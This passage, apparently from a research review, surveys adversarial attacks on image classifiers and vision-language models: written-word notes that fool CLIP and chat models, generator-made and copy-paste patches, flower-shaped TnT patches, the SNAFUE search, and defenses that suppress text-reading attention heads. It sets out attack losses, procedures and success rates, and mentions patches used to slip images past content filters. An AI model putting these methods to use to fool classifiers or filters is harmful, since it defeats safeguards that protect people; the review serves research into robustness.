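If he is right, the picture's representation still contains both the apple and the word, and the error arises when the classifier has to reduce them to one label. Brown and colleagues suspected the same weakness behind the toaster patch. The failure would also be much less alarming than if the note had erased the apple from the representation.

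There is good evidence that CLIP's vision network still captures information about the object when a photograph includes a misleading note. LLaVA is a chat model that processes images with one of OpenAI's CLIP vision networks. In a test on such photographs published in 2026, that network alone chose the right object 33.85% of the time, while the largest LLaVA model tested, using the same network, was right 84.85% of the time. The language model could not have identified the object if the vision network's output had represented only the word.

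But rewording the class phrases is not a complete defense. The four success rates in the table above come from linear probes, which have no class phrases to reword. Also, whoever runs the classifier has to write the better description before knowing what an attacker will put in the picture. Qraitem and colleagues tried to automate this step with software that detects text and logos and adds a description of them to the prompt. This cut success rates by up to 15%, but words remained the most effective kind of attack.

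### An ordinary classifier that learned to use labels

CLIP was trained on captions, so its response to written words is unsurprising. Hernandez and colleagues showed in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* that a network trained only on images and class labels can also learn to respond to written words.

They trained a new ResNet-18 on ten ImageNet classes, with 1,000 pictures per class. Half of the training pictures had the correct class name printed in the top left corner. Every test picture had a randomly chosen, usually wrong class name there. The network classified 58.8% of these correctly, and 69.9% when tested without the misleading labels.

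Hernandez and colleagues used MILAN, their method for describing neurons, to identify 300 units that respond to text, out of 1,024 examined. They removed such units one at a time, starting with those whose removal least harmed performance on ordinary pictures. Removing 13 raised accuracy on mislabelled pictures by 4.9 percentage points, but they needed the mislabelled pictures to know when to stop. With a stopping rule based only on ordinary pictures, they would have removed eight units and gained 3.1 points. Applying the same procedure to all units, not just the text units, gained less than one point.

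The network presumably learned to associate the shapes of the printed names with certain classes, since its training included nothing about what the words mean. The effect was also much weaker than on CLIP. The network's accuracy fell by 11 points, even though using the text had helped on half of its training pictures. The published results don't include how many of the errors matched the printed word, so there is no targeted success rate.

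ImageNet contains a similar association. Qraitem and colleagues describe earlier work that found that Chinese characters often appear in pictures of the class "carton". Models from ResNet-50 to CLIP learned this association and tend to label other pictures with Chinese characters as cartons. The characters don't depict a carton and need not name one, so this case is closer to the noodles and the wok than to the apple and the iPod.

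### Handwritten notes and newer models

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test with real handwriting. Nine people photographed everyday objects beside a sticky note with an unrelated English word written on it, such as "taxi" beside a clock. The dataset has 1,162 photographs, covering 660 objects and 206 words. As a control, the team made a copy of each photograph and painted over the writing in the colour of the note, so the note hides the same part of the scene in both versions.

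Each model chose between only two answers, the object and the written word, so a wrong answer was nearly always the attacker's target. The drop in accuracy between the two versions is effectively the attack's success rate minus the baseline.

| Model | Correct without the word | Correct with the word | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L-14-336 (OpenAI) | 99.22% | 33.85% | 65.37 |
| CLIP RN50 (OpenAI) | 97.76% | 36.61% | 61.15 |
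| SigLIP ViT-B-16 | 99.22% | 81.40% | 17.82 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13B | 98.88% | 58.00% | 40.88 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 98.97% | 84.85% | 14.11 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 97.42% | 81.67% | 15.75 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.23% | 88.12% | 11.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.31% | 91.13% | 8.18 |
| GPT-4o | 99.48% | 96.82% | 2.67 |

The first three are CLIP-type models, which compare pictures with phrases. Across all 99 models of this type in the study, the average drop was 26 points. The other six are chat models that accept pictures. The newest date from 2025, so the table doesn't show how vulnerable the leading models of late 2026 are. The best chat models were already hard to fool in this way, and I expect their successors to be at least as robust.

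The results are strong evidence that a word can shift the answer towards an unrelated class. But as with the generated pictures of horses, having only two options makes the attack easier, so the rates would probably be lower with more options.

Versions of the same CLIP-type network, trained on ten different datasets, correctly classified between 68% and 92% of the photographs with notes. Larger notes reduced accuracy more. Network size showed no clear relation to robustness among the CLIP-type models, but chat models with larger language models tended to do better.

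Computer-printed words had much the same effect as handwriting. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites this finding as a reason for using physical stickers to attack a household robot. It also describes SceneTAP, an attack that uses a language model to plan wording and positions that look natural in the scene.

### Logos and misspelled words

Qraitem and colleagues looked for pasted content that makes a model predict a target class without spelling out the class name. They collected 87,000 logos, graphics and pieces of text from a web dataset and discarded any text that matched a class name exactly. They pasted each candidate at random positions into pictures from the other classes, kept the ones that most often caused that prediction, and then searched for the best position. The pasted content was a tenth of the image's size.

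Some of the text that worked was close to the target's name, such as "senors" for "Senior" and "J^P^N" for "Japan". The graphics without text were less directly related to the target. Red and white designs worked for "Japan", and brown logos and animal symbols worked for "Brown Hair".

Success rates reached 90% for a single item and nearly 100% for some combinations of text and graphics. Text worked best, and graphics without text worked worst. Items found with one model kept up to 90% of their effectiveness on another. To check that the pasted item wasn't merely hiding something important, Qraitem and colleagues covered the same area with a blank mask and excluded any picture that the model then misclassified.

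The textless graphics come closer to a copy-paste attack than a written class name does, because they are ordinary pictures found by searching. But the classes in these tests were closely related. The models had to tell men from women, one age group from another, smiling faces from unsmiling ones, and one aircraft model or country from another. It is odd that a medical symbol makes a model classify an adult as a senior, but the error is small, as it was when a baseball made a model classify a whale as a shark.

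### Switching off the ability to read

If CLIP's response to words comes from a separate part of the network, removing that part should restore the correct answer. Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dyslexify* on CLIP models that use vision transformers. In these networks, a "class token" collects information from the image's tiles, and its final state represents the whole image. Components called attention heads determine which tiles it collects from.

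For each head $h$, the team measured how much of its attention goes to tiles with text:

$$T_h = \sum_{x} \frac{\sum_{t \in \text{text}(x)} A_h(x,t)}{\sum_{t} A_h(x,t)}$$

$A_h(x,t)$ is the attention from the class token to tile $t$ of picture $x$ in head $h$. The team computed the score on 10,000 photographs with text added at the bottom. A few heads, all in the second half of the network, scored far above the rest.

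They then switched off heads in order of their scores, skipping any whose removal didn't help against misleading text, and stopped before accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by a full percentage point. This removed at most 10.1% of the heads and improved accuracy by up to 22.06% on a 100-class version of ImageNet with misleading words. Accuracy on ordinary pictures mostly fell by less than 1%, though one model lost 1.74% on a test of aircraft types.

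Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, find the text heads without using class labels. They split each head's output into features and look at the pictures that activate each one. Pictures that activate an object feature resemble one another, while those that activate a text feature may have only the writing in common. Turning the selected heads' attention away from the picture tiles improved accuracy under attack by up to 46.9% and reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures by up to 1%. A second version changes a head only when its output is unusually strong compared with its output on text-free pictures.

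Both defences have an obvious cost, which is that the model becomes worse at reading text that matters.

These results support part of the rewording reply. Suppressing a small set of heads restores many correct answers, so much of the object information must still be present. The results also distinguish typographic attacks from the baseball attack, which seems to work because one detector responds to stitching as it does to teeth. The note works because the network recognizes the word correctly but gives it too much weight.

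### Whether a word counts as a copy-paste attack

There is a straightforward case for counting the handwritten "iPod" note on an apple as a copy-paste attack between unrelated classes. A note is an ordinary object, and a photograph of one is a natural image that an attacker can paste into another picture without any optimisation. Apples and iPods are unrelated enough, and "iPod" is a wrong answer because the picture contains no iPod, whereas "school bus" is a correct answer for a picture with a school bus pasted into it.

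The argument against counting the note as a copy-paste attack is that such attacks are supposed to cause unexpected errors. Anyone who knows that CLIP can read would expect the word "iPod" to make it more likely to choose the label "iPod", so the result doesn't reveal a strange association between objects. The note would probably also fail the filters that Casper and colleagues used, since CLIP would likely classify a picture of the word alone as an iPod.

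The second view seems more useful for judging pasted objects. Typographic attacks clearly qualify as cross-class attacks, and the word "trash" is about as effective as the best computed patches. But a word that names the target represents the target, so its success is weak evidence about whether adding a teapot could make a model classify a violin as a school bus.

The dollar signs are a better test, because they neither show nor name a piggy bank. They worked on 36.4% of the images, most of which probably had nothing to do with money. Even so, most people would also link dollar signs with piggy banks, but wouldn't link a baseball with a shark.

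## Patches made by image generators, and the bee-to-fly attack

The computed patches that most reliably change a classifier's answer to an unrelated class are hard for people to interpret. They may contain a hint of fur or an eye, but nobody could guess from them which real object would have the same effect. Pasted igloos and baseballs are easier to understand, but people had to find them by studying neurons, and they mostly changed the classifier's answer to a similar class. In 2021 Casper and colleagues tried to combine the two approaches by having a program search for patches made with an image generator, so that a person might recognise something in the result and then test the real object.

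Casper and colleagues took the idea from animals such as the ringlet butterfly, whose wings have eye-like spots that startle predators. The spots work on many predators and against many backgrounds, and a person can describe them in a word. Casper and colleagues also showed a ResNet-50 a photograph of a mimic octopus, which copies a sea snake's bands but not its shape, and the network classified it as a sea snake.

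### Changing a generator's activations instead of pixels

An image generator turns a list of numbers into a picture. Casper and colleagues used BigGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN). As a GAN trains, a second network called the discriminator learns to distinguish the generator's pictures from real photographs, and the generator learns to make pictures that the discriminator classifies as real.

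Like a classifier, a generator works in layers, each passing its activations to the next. Changing activations halfway through the generator alters shapes and textures in the finished picture, rather than single pixels. The program therefore keeps both networks' weights fixed and adjusts $\delta$, a change to the activations of one generator layer. The later layers turn the changed activations into a picture.

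Casper and colleagues call the results feature-level attacks, and made them in three main ways:

- In a patch attack, the generator makes a small square picture, which the program pastes into a photograph.
- In a region attack, the program replaces one block of activations while the generator is making a whole scene, so the change blends into its surroundings.
- In a generalised patch attack, the program starts from a region attack and finds the tenth of the pixels that changed most. It cuts out that shape and pastes it into other images.

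The square patches generally worked best. They covered one sixteenth of the image, or 56 by 56 pixels in a 224-by-224 image. The other two kinds could change an eighth of the image.

### The loss, term by term

The program searches for the $\delta$ that solves

$$\arg\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,l}\Big[L_{\text{x-ent}}\big(C(A(x,\delta,t,l)),\, y_{\text{targ}}\big) + L_{\text{reg}}\big(A(x,\delta,t,l)\big)\Big]$$

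As in the toaster objective of Brown and colleagues, $x$ is a random source image, $t$ is a random transformation, and $l$ is a random location. $A$ produces the altered image, and $C$ is the classifier under attack. The first loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that $C$ gives to the target class $y_{\text{targ}}$. Minimizing this loss is the same as maximizing the toaster objective.

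The second loss is new. Its first term looks at the altered image, and the other three at the patch on its own, resized to fill a whole picture:

$$L_{\text{reg}} = \lambda_1 V + \lambda_2 F + \lambda_3 H + \lambda_4 \log q$$

Each $\lambda$ sets how much its term counts:

- $V$, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Penalising it discourages the grainy patterns typical of pixel patches.
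- $F$ is the discriminator's loss for the patch, which is small when the patch passes for a real photograph.
- $H$ is the entropy of a second classifier's answer, which measures how undecided that classifier is about the patch. If it spread its probability evenly over 1,000 classes, the entropy would be about 6.9, and if it were certain, 0. This term therefore favours a patch that clearly looks like something.
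- $q$ is the probability that the second classifier gives to the target class for the patch alone. Its logarithm falls as $q$ does, so this term favours a patch that the classifier does not recognise as the target.

Casper and colleagues call the last three the "disguise" terms. Together they favour a realistic picture of a specific object other than the target, and the optimisation determines which object. The patches are meant to help people learn which realistic features cause mistakes, so it doesn't matter whether they would fool a person.

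The disguises aren't perfect. One patch with the target "pufferfish" looked like a crane, and the network classified it as a crane when it filled the whole image, but its colours and patterning were a little like a pufferfish's. Casper and colleagues suspect that shrinking the patch to the size used in the attack may make the fine, crane-like details less prominent and the pufferfish-like ones more so. A patch could therefore pass the disguise test at full size and still resemble its target in the attack itself.

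### Universal patches with random targets

Casper and colleagues compared seven versions of the method to find out what each part contributes. One was the full method. Four each left out one component: the generator, the discriminator term, the entropy term or the cross-entropy term. The sixth kept the generator but dropped all three disguise terms. The seventh also dropped the generator, making it essentially the 2017 pixel method.

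For each version, they computed universal patches for random target classes until they had 250 that the network did not classify as the target on their own. They then put each patch on 100 source images and measured the network's average confidence in the target class. Since the targets were random, most pairs of source and target classes must have been unrelated.

The pixel method was the least effective of the seven at raising the target-class confidence, but the test conditions put it at a disadvantage. The patches covered about 6% of the image, while the toaster patch needed about 10% to succeed 90% of the time. The test also excluded every patch that the network recognised as its target, and pixel patches tend to look a bit like their targets. The result therefore applies only to disguised patches of one size, and doesn't show that generators are better than the pixel method in general.

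Plain photographs did far worse than any of the computed patches. Resized photographs of the target class gave an average confidence of 0.0024 in this test, and pieces cut from the centres of such photographs gave 0.0018. The photographs were chosen at random, so a search might find better ones. But the gap is so large that the generated patches must contain more than an ordinary likeness of the target, even though they look much more like photographs than the toaster patch does.

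Confidence varied widely from patch to patch, and Casper and colleagues attribute this largely to the random choice of target. LaVAN's baseballs and volcanoes differed in the same way. The team also treats the share of patches with an average confidence above 0.5 as a lower bound on the success rate, which isn't quite right. A patch with an average of 0.6 could succeed on only a fifth of the images, if it gave those a confidence of 1 and the rest just under 0.5, with another class slightly ahead.

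In a separate test of transfer between models, they computed patches against AlexNet, VGG19, Inception-v3, DenseNet121, a vision transformer and two adversarially trained networks, then tried them on a held-out ResNet-50. Many failed, but a sizeable fraction reached an average confidence above 0.1. That is about a hundred times what an even spread over the classes would give, but far too low for a reliable attack.

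### Ten printed patches and nine objects

Casper and colleagues also generated 100 new patches with all the disguise terms, printed the ten with the highest average confidence, and photographed each beside nine objects: a backpack, a banana, a bath towel, a lemon, a pair of jeans, a spatula, sunglasses, toilet tissue and a toaster. The network had classified all nine objects correctly without a patch.

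Over the 90 photographs, the average target-class confidence was 0.312, with a standard deviation of 0.318, so the patches did very little in some photographs and worked well in others. The photographs reuse the same ten patches and nine objects, so they provide less evidence than 90 independent trials would.

According to the team, the patches lost less than half of their effectiveness when printed. Their average on screen must therefore have been below about 0.62, and these were the best ten of 100. Universal patches that are small, printed and disguised all at once seem possible but unreliable. Casper and colleagues report that the more of these properties they required together, the less successful the attacks were and the more patches they had to screen.

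Still, this is better evidence that patches work between unrelated classes than the banana and toaster sticker demonstration, which the 2017 paper reported for a single scene. Ten random targets and nine household objects give 90 combinations, few of which can have paired closely related classes.

### From coloured circles to a traffic light

A patch that contains a recognisable shape may fool a classifier because of that shape or because of a faint pattern that nobody notices. Casper and colleagues tested this by replacing the generated patch with a photograph of a real object that resembles it. If the photograph also fools the classifier, the visible shape probably matters. They also point out that such attacks are of practical interest because people have pasted small images into pornographic pictures to get them past automatic filters.

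Some shapes in the patches reflect associations that a classifier ought to have. Patches with the target "barbershop", for example, had stripes like those on a barber's pole. Patches for "bikini" showed a particular type of skin, which the team gives as an example of a harmful association.

The procedure for copy-paste attacks had four steps:

1. They chose a source and a target class and computed several class-universal patches for the pair, without the disguise terms.
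2. They looked through the patches for shapes that resembled natural objects.
3. They collected photographs of those objects, and for all pairs but one limited themselves to trying ten.
4. They pasted the photographs into 50 images of the source class.

The best-known result is an attack that makes a network classify bees as flies. Casper and colleagues first computed a pixel patch for this attack, but it contained only fine-grained patterns and no coherent objects. The patches they made with an image generator for the same two classes contained coloured circles, which led the team to try a traffic light. In the example at the front of the paper, the network gave a photograph of a bee a 55% probability of being "bee". After the team pasted in a traffic light, the network gave it a 97% probability of being "fly".

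The network gave "bee" only 55% before the traffic light was pasted in, so it wasn't very sure of this bee to begin with, but the traffic light still had a large effect. Before the change, "fly" had at most 45%, so the ratio of "fly" to "bee" was at most 0.45/0.55, or about 0.8. Afterwards "bee" had at most 3%, and the ratio was at least 0.97/0.03, or about 32. The traffic light multiplied the ratio by at least 39, which means that the gap between the two classes' logits moved by at least 3.7 in favour of "fly".

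It is less clear how often this happens. For each pair, the paper shows only the six of the 50 images on which the target-class confidence rose most, and gives the average confidence before and after for those six. There were up to ten photographs to choose from and 50 images to paste them into, so each set of six came from as many as 500 combinations. A traffic light that failed on the other 44 bee images could have produced the same six results, so calculating a success rate would require the results for all 50. Casper and colleagues describe their evaluation as a proof of concept, and it does show that a person can look at the generated patches and correctly guess a real object that will work.

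The second step also depends heavily on the viewer's interpretation. Coloured circles could also be seen as balls, and the paper at one point describes the flaw as bee features plus colourful balls. The team could therefore have tried balloons if a traffic light had failed.

### Why a traffic light favours "fly"

A second attack used a blue object to change the classifier's label from "Indian elephant" to "African elephant". Neither the traffic light nor the blue object has any obvious connection with its target class, which raises the question of why an optimiser would produce them.

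Much of the answer lies in the source class. For the toaster patch, the pull away from any one source class counted for very little, but for a class-universal patch the source class is always the same. If "bee" and "fly" share nearly all the probability, the gradient of the objective for a single image simplifies to

$$\nabla \log \Pr(\text{fly}) \approx \Pr(\text{bee})\,\big(\nabla z_{\text{fly}} - \nabla z_{\text{bee}}\big)$$

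The optimisation then favours anything that raises the "fly" score relative to the "bee" score, even if it lowers both. So a traffic light may work just by weakening the evidence for a bee while leaving a small winged insect in the picture, even if the network detects nothing fly-like in the light itself. The paper doesn't test a noise patch of the same size, which would have helped to show how much of the effect comes from hiding part of the bee.

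Casper and colleagues found some support for the importance of the source class when they tried a simpler method, inspired by the activation atlas. For each class, they computed six pictures that raise its score as far as possible, and looked for the same clues. The pictures for "fly" contained limited evidence of anything like a traffic light, and those for "African elephant" were no bluer than those for "Indian elephant". The team judged the pictures by eye, but they already knew what to look for, which should have made the clues easier to find.

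This kind of attack depends on the source and target classes being similar. In a photograph of an Indian elephant, the score for "African elephant" is already high, so a small difference in how blue affects the two scores may be enough to reverse their order, but it would not be enough to change the label from an elephant to a fly.

Most of the team's other class-specific work also used pairs of closely related classes. In one experiment, they retrained the network on patched and unpatched images from five pairs: great white sharks and grey whales, alligators and crocodiles, lions and tigers, frying pans and woks, and scuba divers and snorkels. When the network chose only between the two classes in a pair, retraining raised its combined accuracy on patched and unpatched images by an average of 60 percentage points for square patches.

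### Traffic light to fly

Casper and colleagues also tried to make the network classify traffic lights as flies, two classes that are not similar by any reasonable measure. The generated patches for this pair differed from those for bees, and the team pasted a bee into the traffic-light pictures.

| Source class | Pasted content | Target class | Source and target | Pasted content and target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
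| bee | traffic light | fly | similar | unrelated |
| Indian elephant | blue object | African elephant | similar | unrelated |
| traffic light | bee | fly | unrelated | similar |

Only the last row has unrelated source and target classes, and it is also the only one in which the pasted object resembles the target. A classifier that labels a picture containing a bee as "fly" has confused two insects. Hernandez and colleagues had a similar result with the half track and the "amphibian" class, although they interpreted it as a confusion between unrelated classes. Casper and colleagues were more careful, writing that they do not claim these examples are necessarily adversarial and include them to show that the generated patches depend on the source images.

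The pair works well for that purpose because both attacks combine the same two objects and have the same target, but swap which object is the scene and which is the patch. The optimisation can focus on what distinguishes a fly from a bee when the scene already contains an insect. In a traffic light scene, it has to supply nearly all the evidence for a fly, and the easiest way to do that is to draw an insect.

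The bee-to-fly attack counts as a failed copy-paste attack between unrelated classes. A clear success would have needed an object that isn't an insect and doesn't look like one, and the team found none. This was also the only pair for which they didn't limit themselves to ten photographs, and even the extra tries produced nothing better than a bee.

The case also shows a gap in the disguise test. The photograph of the bee passes if the network labels it "bee", because the top answer isn't the target. The stricter 2022 screen would probably have rejected it, since "fly" is probably among the network's top ten classes for a bee.

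One failed pair is weak evidence that such attacks are impossible. There may be an object that makes this ResNet-50 classify pictures of traffic lights as flies, and a person looking through a few generated patches could easily miss it. But we can still learn something about the method from the failure, because the same team, using the same network and procedure, did find unrelated objects that worked for the similar pairs.

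### Flower patches that work on any image

Doan, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *TnT Attacks! Universal Naturalistic Adversarial Patches Against Deep Neural Network Systems*, also used an image generator to find patches, and got much higher success rates between unrelated classes. Their patches, called TnTs, look like flowers, which they chose because a flower on a shirt or hat would attract little suspicion.

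They trained a small GAN on 945 pictures of flowers from Google Images. It takes in 128 numbers, written $z$, and outputs a flower. Where Casper and colleagues altered the generator's internal activations, Doan and colleagues changed only these inputs, so every patch is something the generator could have produced anyway. The program removes the flower's background, pastes the flower into the lower right corner of a batch of images, and computes

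$$L = \ell(x', y_{\text{target}}) - \lambda\,\ell(x', y_{\text{source}})$$

where $x'$ is a patched image and $\ell$ is cross-entropy. Reducing the first part raises the probability of the target class, and the second part pushes down the correct class, which helps the search finish sooner. The program moves each of the 128 numbers by 0.01 in the direction that lowers $L$, up to 20 times. If the flower still doesn't fool enough of the images, it starts again from a new random flower.

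Doan and colleagues chose the targets at random and searched with only 100 images. They then tested the finished flowers on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images:

| Target class | Network | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| custard apple | VGG-16 | 94.14% |
| artichoke | Inception-v3 | 94.51% |
| pineapple | WideResNet50 | 94.21% |
| conch | WideResNet50 | 95.13% |

These results show that the patches work on at least some images from almost every source class. The conch flower patch failed on about 2,435 images. With 50 images per class, it could have failed completely on at most 48 classes. Its position made little difference to its success rate, which stayed between 91.76% and 96.52% across nine positions, including all four corners and the centre.

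The flowers are larger, though, covering 10% to 20% of the image, compared with about 6% for the patches of Casper and colleagues. According to *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection* (2022), TnTs succeeded up to three times as often as LaVAN patches on the same images. LaVAN patches were designed to cover only 2% of the image, so size may explain part of the difference in success rates.

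A flower covering 20% of the picture made a face-recognition network classify other people as Barack Obama up to 97.28% of the time. This provides little evidence about attacks between unrelated classes, because all the network's classes are faces, but it shows that the method isn't limited to ImageNet.

### Real flowers did not work

Doan and colleagues' generated picture of a flower had a success rate of 95%, but photographs of real flowers were much less effective. They pasted 256 of the photographs used to train the generator into the lower right corner of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, at about 20% of the image. The network's error rate rose from 21.1% to 30.49%, compared with 24.85% for plain coloured patches.

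These figures count every wrong answer, including mistakes the network makes without a patch, so a typical real flower must have produced the target class even less often.

The standard deviation across the 256 flowers was 0.378 percentage points, which Doan and colleagues take to mean that no flower stood out. If one flower had caused errors on 95% of the images and the others on about 30%, that flower alone would have raised the standard deviation to about four points.

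So a generated flower can fool the classifier when real flowers from the same collection can't. Casper and colleagues tested real traffic lights to check whether a generated patch worked because of the object it seemed to show. Real traffic lights worked in their test, but real flowers don't work here, so although people may see a flower in the generated patch, something else about it fools the classifier.

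Doan and colleagues measured naturalness by asking 250 people which of nine patches looked natural, and the flowers scored much better than LaVAN patches or those made with the 2017 method. This result matters for an attack meant to escape notice, but it doesn't show which features a network detects in the flowers. An artichoke is a flower bud, and pineapples and custard apples have a regular, scaly surface that petals could resemble. WideResNet50 might therefore detect pineapple features in a patch that people see as a flower.

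Kazoom and colleagues define "target-class success" as the share of patches that a classifier assigns to the target class when they are shown alone, and they report 94.61% for TnT. Taken literally, this figure means that nearly all the flowers would fail the disguise test. However, their comparison of TnT with other methods may be unreliable, because it lists PS-GAN, an earlier generator-based method, as a targeted attack with 95% success, while Doan and colleagues describe PS-GAN as untargeted.

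Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021), in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, searched an image generator's outputs for natural-looking patches that lower a detector's score for an object such as a person. They limited how far the search could move from its starting point, because image quality drops further away. These patches succeed when the detector misses the object, so there is no target class to compare with the source class.

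### Choosing the picture and the target separately

With flowers, the attacker chooses the target but must accept whatever flower the search finds. In a 2026 workshop paper at WACV, a computer vision conference, Kazoom and colleagues let the attacker choose the seed picture as well. To keep the patch close to the seed, their training loss penalises differences between the two pictures' pixels and between the features a VGG16 network extracts from them.

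The three examples at the front of the paper keep the source class, the pasted content and the target class well apart:

| Source class | Pasted content | Target class |
|---|---|---|
| rickshaw | dog | Indian elephant |
| sports car | dog | theatre |
| minivan | vest | monarch butterfly |

The dog patch makes the network classify a rickshaw as an elephant, but the network probably already classifies the patch itself as an elephant, because the generator has altered the dog and its patches fail the disguise test in most of the successful settings. The generator has altered the vest too. If the same attacks worked with ordinary photographs of a dog and a vest, they would be the clearest copy-paste attacks between unrelated classes in the literature. Testing whether the dog itself matters would require pasting in the seed picture before the generator changes it, as Doan and colleagues did with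 their real flowers.

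## Automated search for natural patches between similar classes

In the copy-paste attacks of 2019 to 2022, a person had to choose the object to paste. This limits how many pairs of classes anyone can test, and an attempt may fail only because the person chose the wrong object.

In 2022 Casper and colleagues introduced SNAFUE ("search for natural adversarial features using embeddings"), a program that finds natural patches automatically. It starts with generated patches that already fool the network, then searches about 250,000 photographs for the ones the network processes most similarly to those patches.

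### How the search works

The network under attack is a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet. Suppose the source class is "envelope" and the target class is "carton". The program then goes through five steps:

1. It trains 30 patches with an image generator, each meant to make any picture of an envelope come out as "carton", and keeps the ten that work best.
2. It runs these ten through the network and records the activity of the 512 neurons in the layer just before the class scores. This list of 512 numbers is the patch's embedding.
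3. It compares the ten embeddings with the embedding of every photograph in its collection, and ranks the photographs by their closest match.
4. It takes the top 300, leaving out any photograph for which the network already has "carton" among its ten most likely classes.
5. It pastes each of the 300 into all 50 validation pictures of envelopes at random positions, and keeps the ten that raise the average probability of "carton" the most.

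The generated patches are similar to the 2021 ones. The program still penalises patches that look like the target class, but it no longer pushes them to look realistic, presumably because people no longer need to recognise anything in them. It also adjusts both the generator's inputs and its internal activations, which gave better patches.

The collection has 265,457 images. They come from the ImageNet validation set, TinyImageNet (a version with small pictures), OpenSurfaces (photographs of materials and surfaces) and Broden (a dataset for working out what neurons respond to). Four more images belong to a separate test with planted flaws. The sizes Casper and colleagues list for these sources add up to exactly 20,000 less than the total, possibly because they left out TinyImageNet's 20,000 validation and test images.

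Embeddings make the search practical by reducing the number of photographs to test. Pasting every photograph into 50 pictures would take about 13 million runs of the network for each pair of classes, while testing 300 takes 15,000. The program computes the photographs' embeddings once and reuses them for every pair. Most of the remaining computation goes into training the generated patches, which takes 2,048 insertions per patch, or about 61,000 for all 30.

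The pasted photographs are 100 by 100 pixels in a 256 by 256 image, or about 15% of the area. That is more than twice the share that the square patches covered in 2021, and the larger area makes the attack easier.

### Weighting the features and ranking the photographs

Ten patches that all fool the network will have some features in common and others that only one or two of them happen to have. The common ones are more likely to be the reason the patches work, so the program gives them more weight. If $\mu_j$ is the average activity of neuron $j$ over the ten generated patches, and $\sigma_j$ is its standard deviation, the weight of that neuron is

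$$w_j = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\sigma_j}{\mu_j}\right)$$

A neuron that is equally active for all ten patches gets a weight of 1, and one whose activity varies by more than its own average gets 0. (The published formula also adds a tiny constant to $\mu_j$ to avoid dividing by zero.) The program multiplies the generated patches' embeddings $v_i$ by these weights, entry by entry, and leaves the photographs' embeddings $u$ as they are. It then computes the cosine similarity of each pair:

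$$s(u, v_i) = \frac{u \cdot (w \odot v_i)}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert w \odot v_i \rVert}$$

A photograph's score is its highest similarity with any of the generated patches.

A small invented case shows what the weights do. Suppose an embedding has only three entries, for fur, metal and grass, and there are two generated patches, with embeddings (4, 3, 0) and (4, 1, 3). Fur has the same value in both, so its weight is 1. Metal has an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41, so its weight is about 0.29. Grass has an average of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 2.12, so its weight is 0. The weighted embeddings are (4, 0.88, 0) and (4, 0.29, 0), and three photographs score as follows:

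| Photograph | Embedding | Best similarity without weights | Best similarity with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat on a sofa | (5, 1, 1) | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| sheep in a field | (4, 0, 4) | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| kettle | (1, 5, 0) | 0.75 | 0.40 |

Without weights, the sheep ranks first because the second patch happens to contain something like grass. But the first patch fools the network without any grass, so grass probably isn't what fools it. With weights, the cat ranks first.

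The program also multiplies each generated patch's whole embedding by a second weight, between 0 and 1, based on how well the patch worked. As far as I can see, this does almost nothing, because cosine similarity depends only on a vector's direction, which rescaling doesn't change. The exception is the weakest of the ten patches, which gets a weight of 0 and drops out.

Because the ranking ignores length, it also places a photograph that activates the right mixture of features only weakly as high as one that activates them strongly. The program has to filter out the weak ones in the last step, when it pastes the photographs in.

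In a separate test on 100 class pairs, Casper and colleagues varied the number of generated patches and the number of photographs screened. Screening more photographs improved the results, but varying the number of generated patches between 4 and 64 made little difference, probably because patches for the same pair tend to resemble one another. A few patches are therefore enough, which reduces the computation needed, but similar patches may all miss a second weakness in that pair.

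### Repeating nine earlier attacks

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether the program could do what people had done by hand. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, they ran it on all nine successful copy-paste attacks they knew of against ImageNet networks. Each success rate below is an average over the ten photographs the program chose.

| Source class | Target class | Original attack | Source images | Success rate |
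|---|---|---|---|---|
| snorkel | scuba diver | Carter and colleagues, 2019 | whole class | 33.8% |
| grey whale | great white shark | Carter and colleagues, 2019 | whole class | 32.6% |
| frying pan | wok | Carter and colleagues, 2019 | whole class | 30.6% |
| Indian elephant | African elephant | Casper and colleagues, 2021 | whole class | 40.8% |
| bee | fly | Casper and colleagues, 2021 | whole class | 25.0% |
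| pufferfish | lionfish | Casper and colleagues, 2021 | whole class | 23.6% |
| pretzel | hermit crab | Hernandez and colleagues, 2022 | one image | 92.8% |
| snowplow | jeep | Hernandez and colleagues, 2022 | one image | 82.4% |
| container ship | amphibian | Hernandez and colleagues, 2022 | one image | 67.2% |

The program found photographs that worked as patches for every pair. For most pairs, they showed much the same things people had thought of, along with some that nobody had. The human guesses were therefore reasonable.

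The 2021 work gave no success rate for the bee and the fly. Here it is 25%, averaged over ten photographs and the whole class of bees. This figure doesn't apply to the traffic light itself, and the network is different, but it suggests that the six images displayed in 2021 were well above average.

The three 2019 pairs have rates a little above 30%, not far from the 2 in 5 that Carter and colleagues got with patches they had chosen by eye. The networks, patch positions and counting methods all differ, but the similar results suggest that automated search finds more patches without making them much stronger.

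The much higher success rates in the last three rows come from an easier test. The replication used the same single pictures as Hernandez and colleagues, so the program could tune its generated patches to one image and pick the ten photographs that worked best on it. The 92.8% rate means that the attack nearly always worked on one particular pretzel, but it doesn't measure how well the attack works on other pretzels.

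These rows also name the source classes, which help determine which attacks crossed between unrelated classes. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* describes the three source images as containing no animals or vehicles, but container ships and snowplows are vehicles, and so is the "amphibian" in this class list. Two of the three attacks therefore changed the classifier's prediction from one vehicle to another.

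A pretzel and a hermit crab, however, are unrelated by any ordinary standard, and this copy-paste attack has the highest success rate in the table. How strong this evidence is depends on details that the success rate doesn't capture, such as how close the network already was to classifying that picture as "hermit crab" (a coiled brown pretzel might look a bit like a shell) and whether the chosen photographs look like crabs. I think it is good evidence that a copy-paste attack between unrelated classes can work on one picture.

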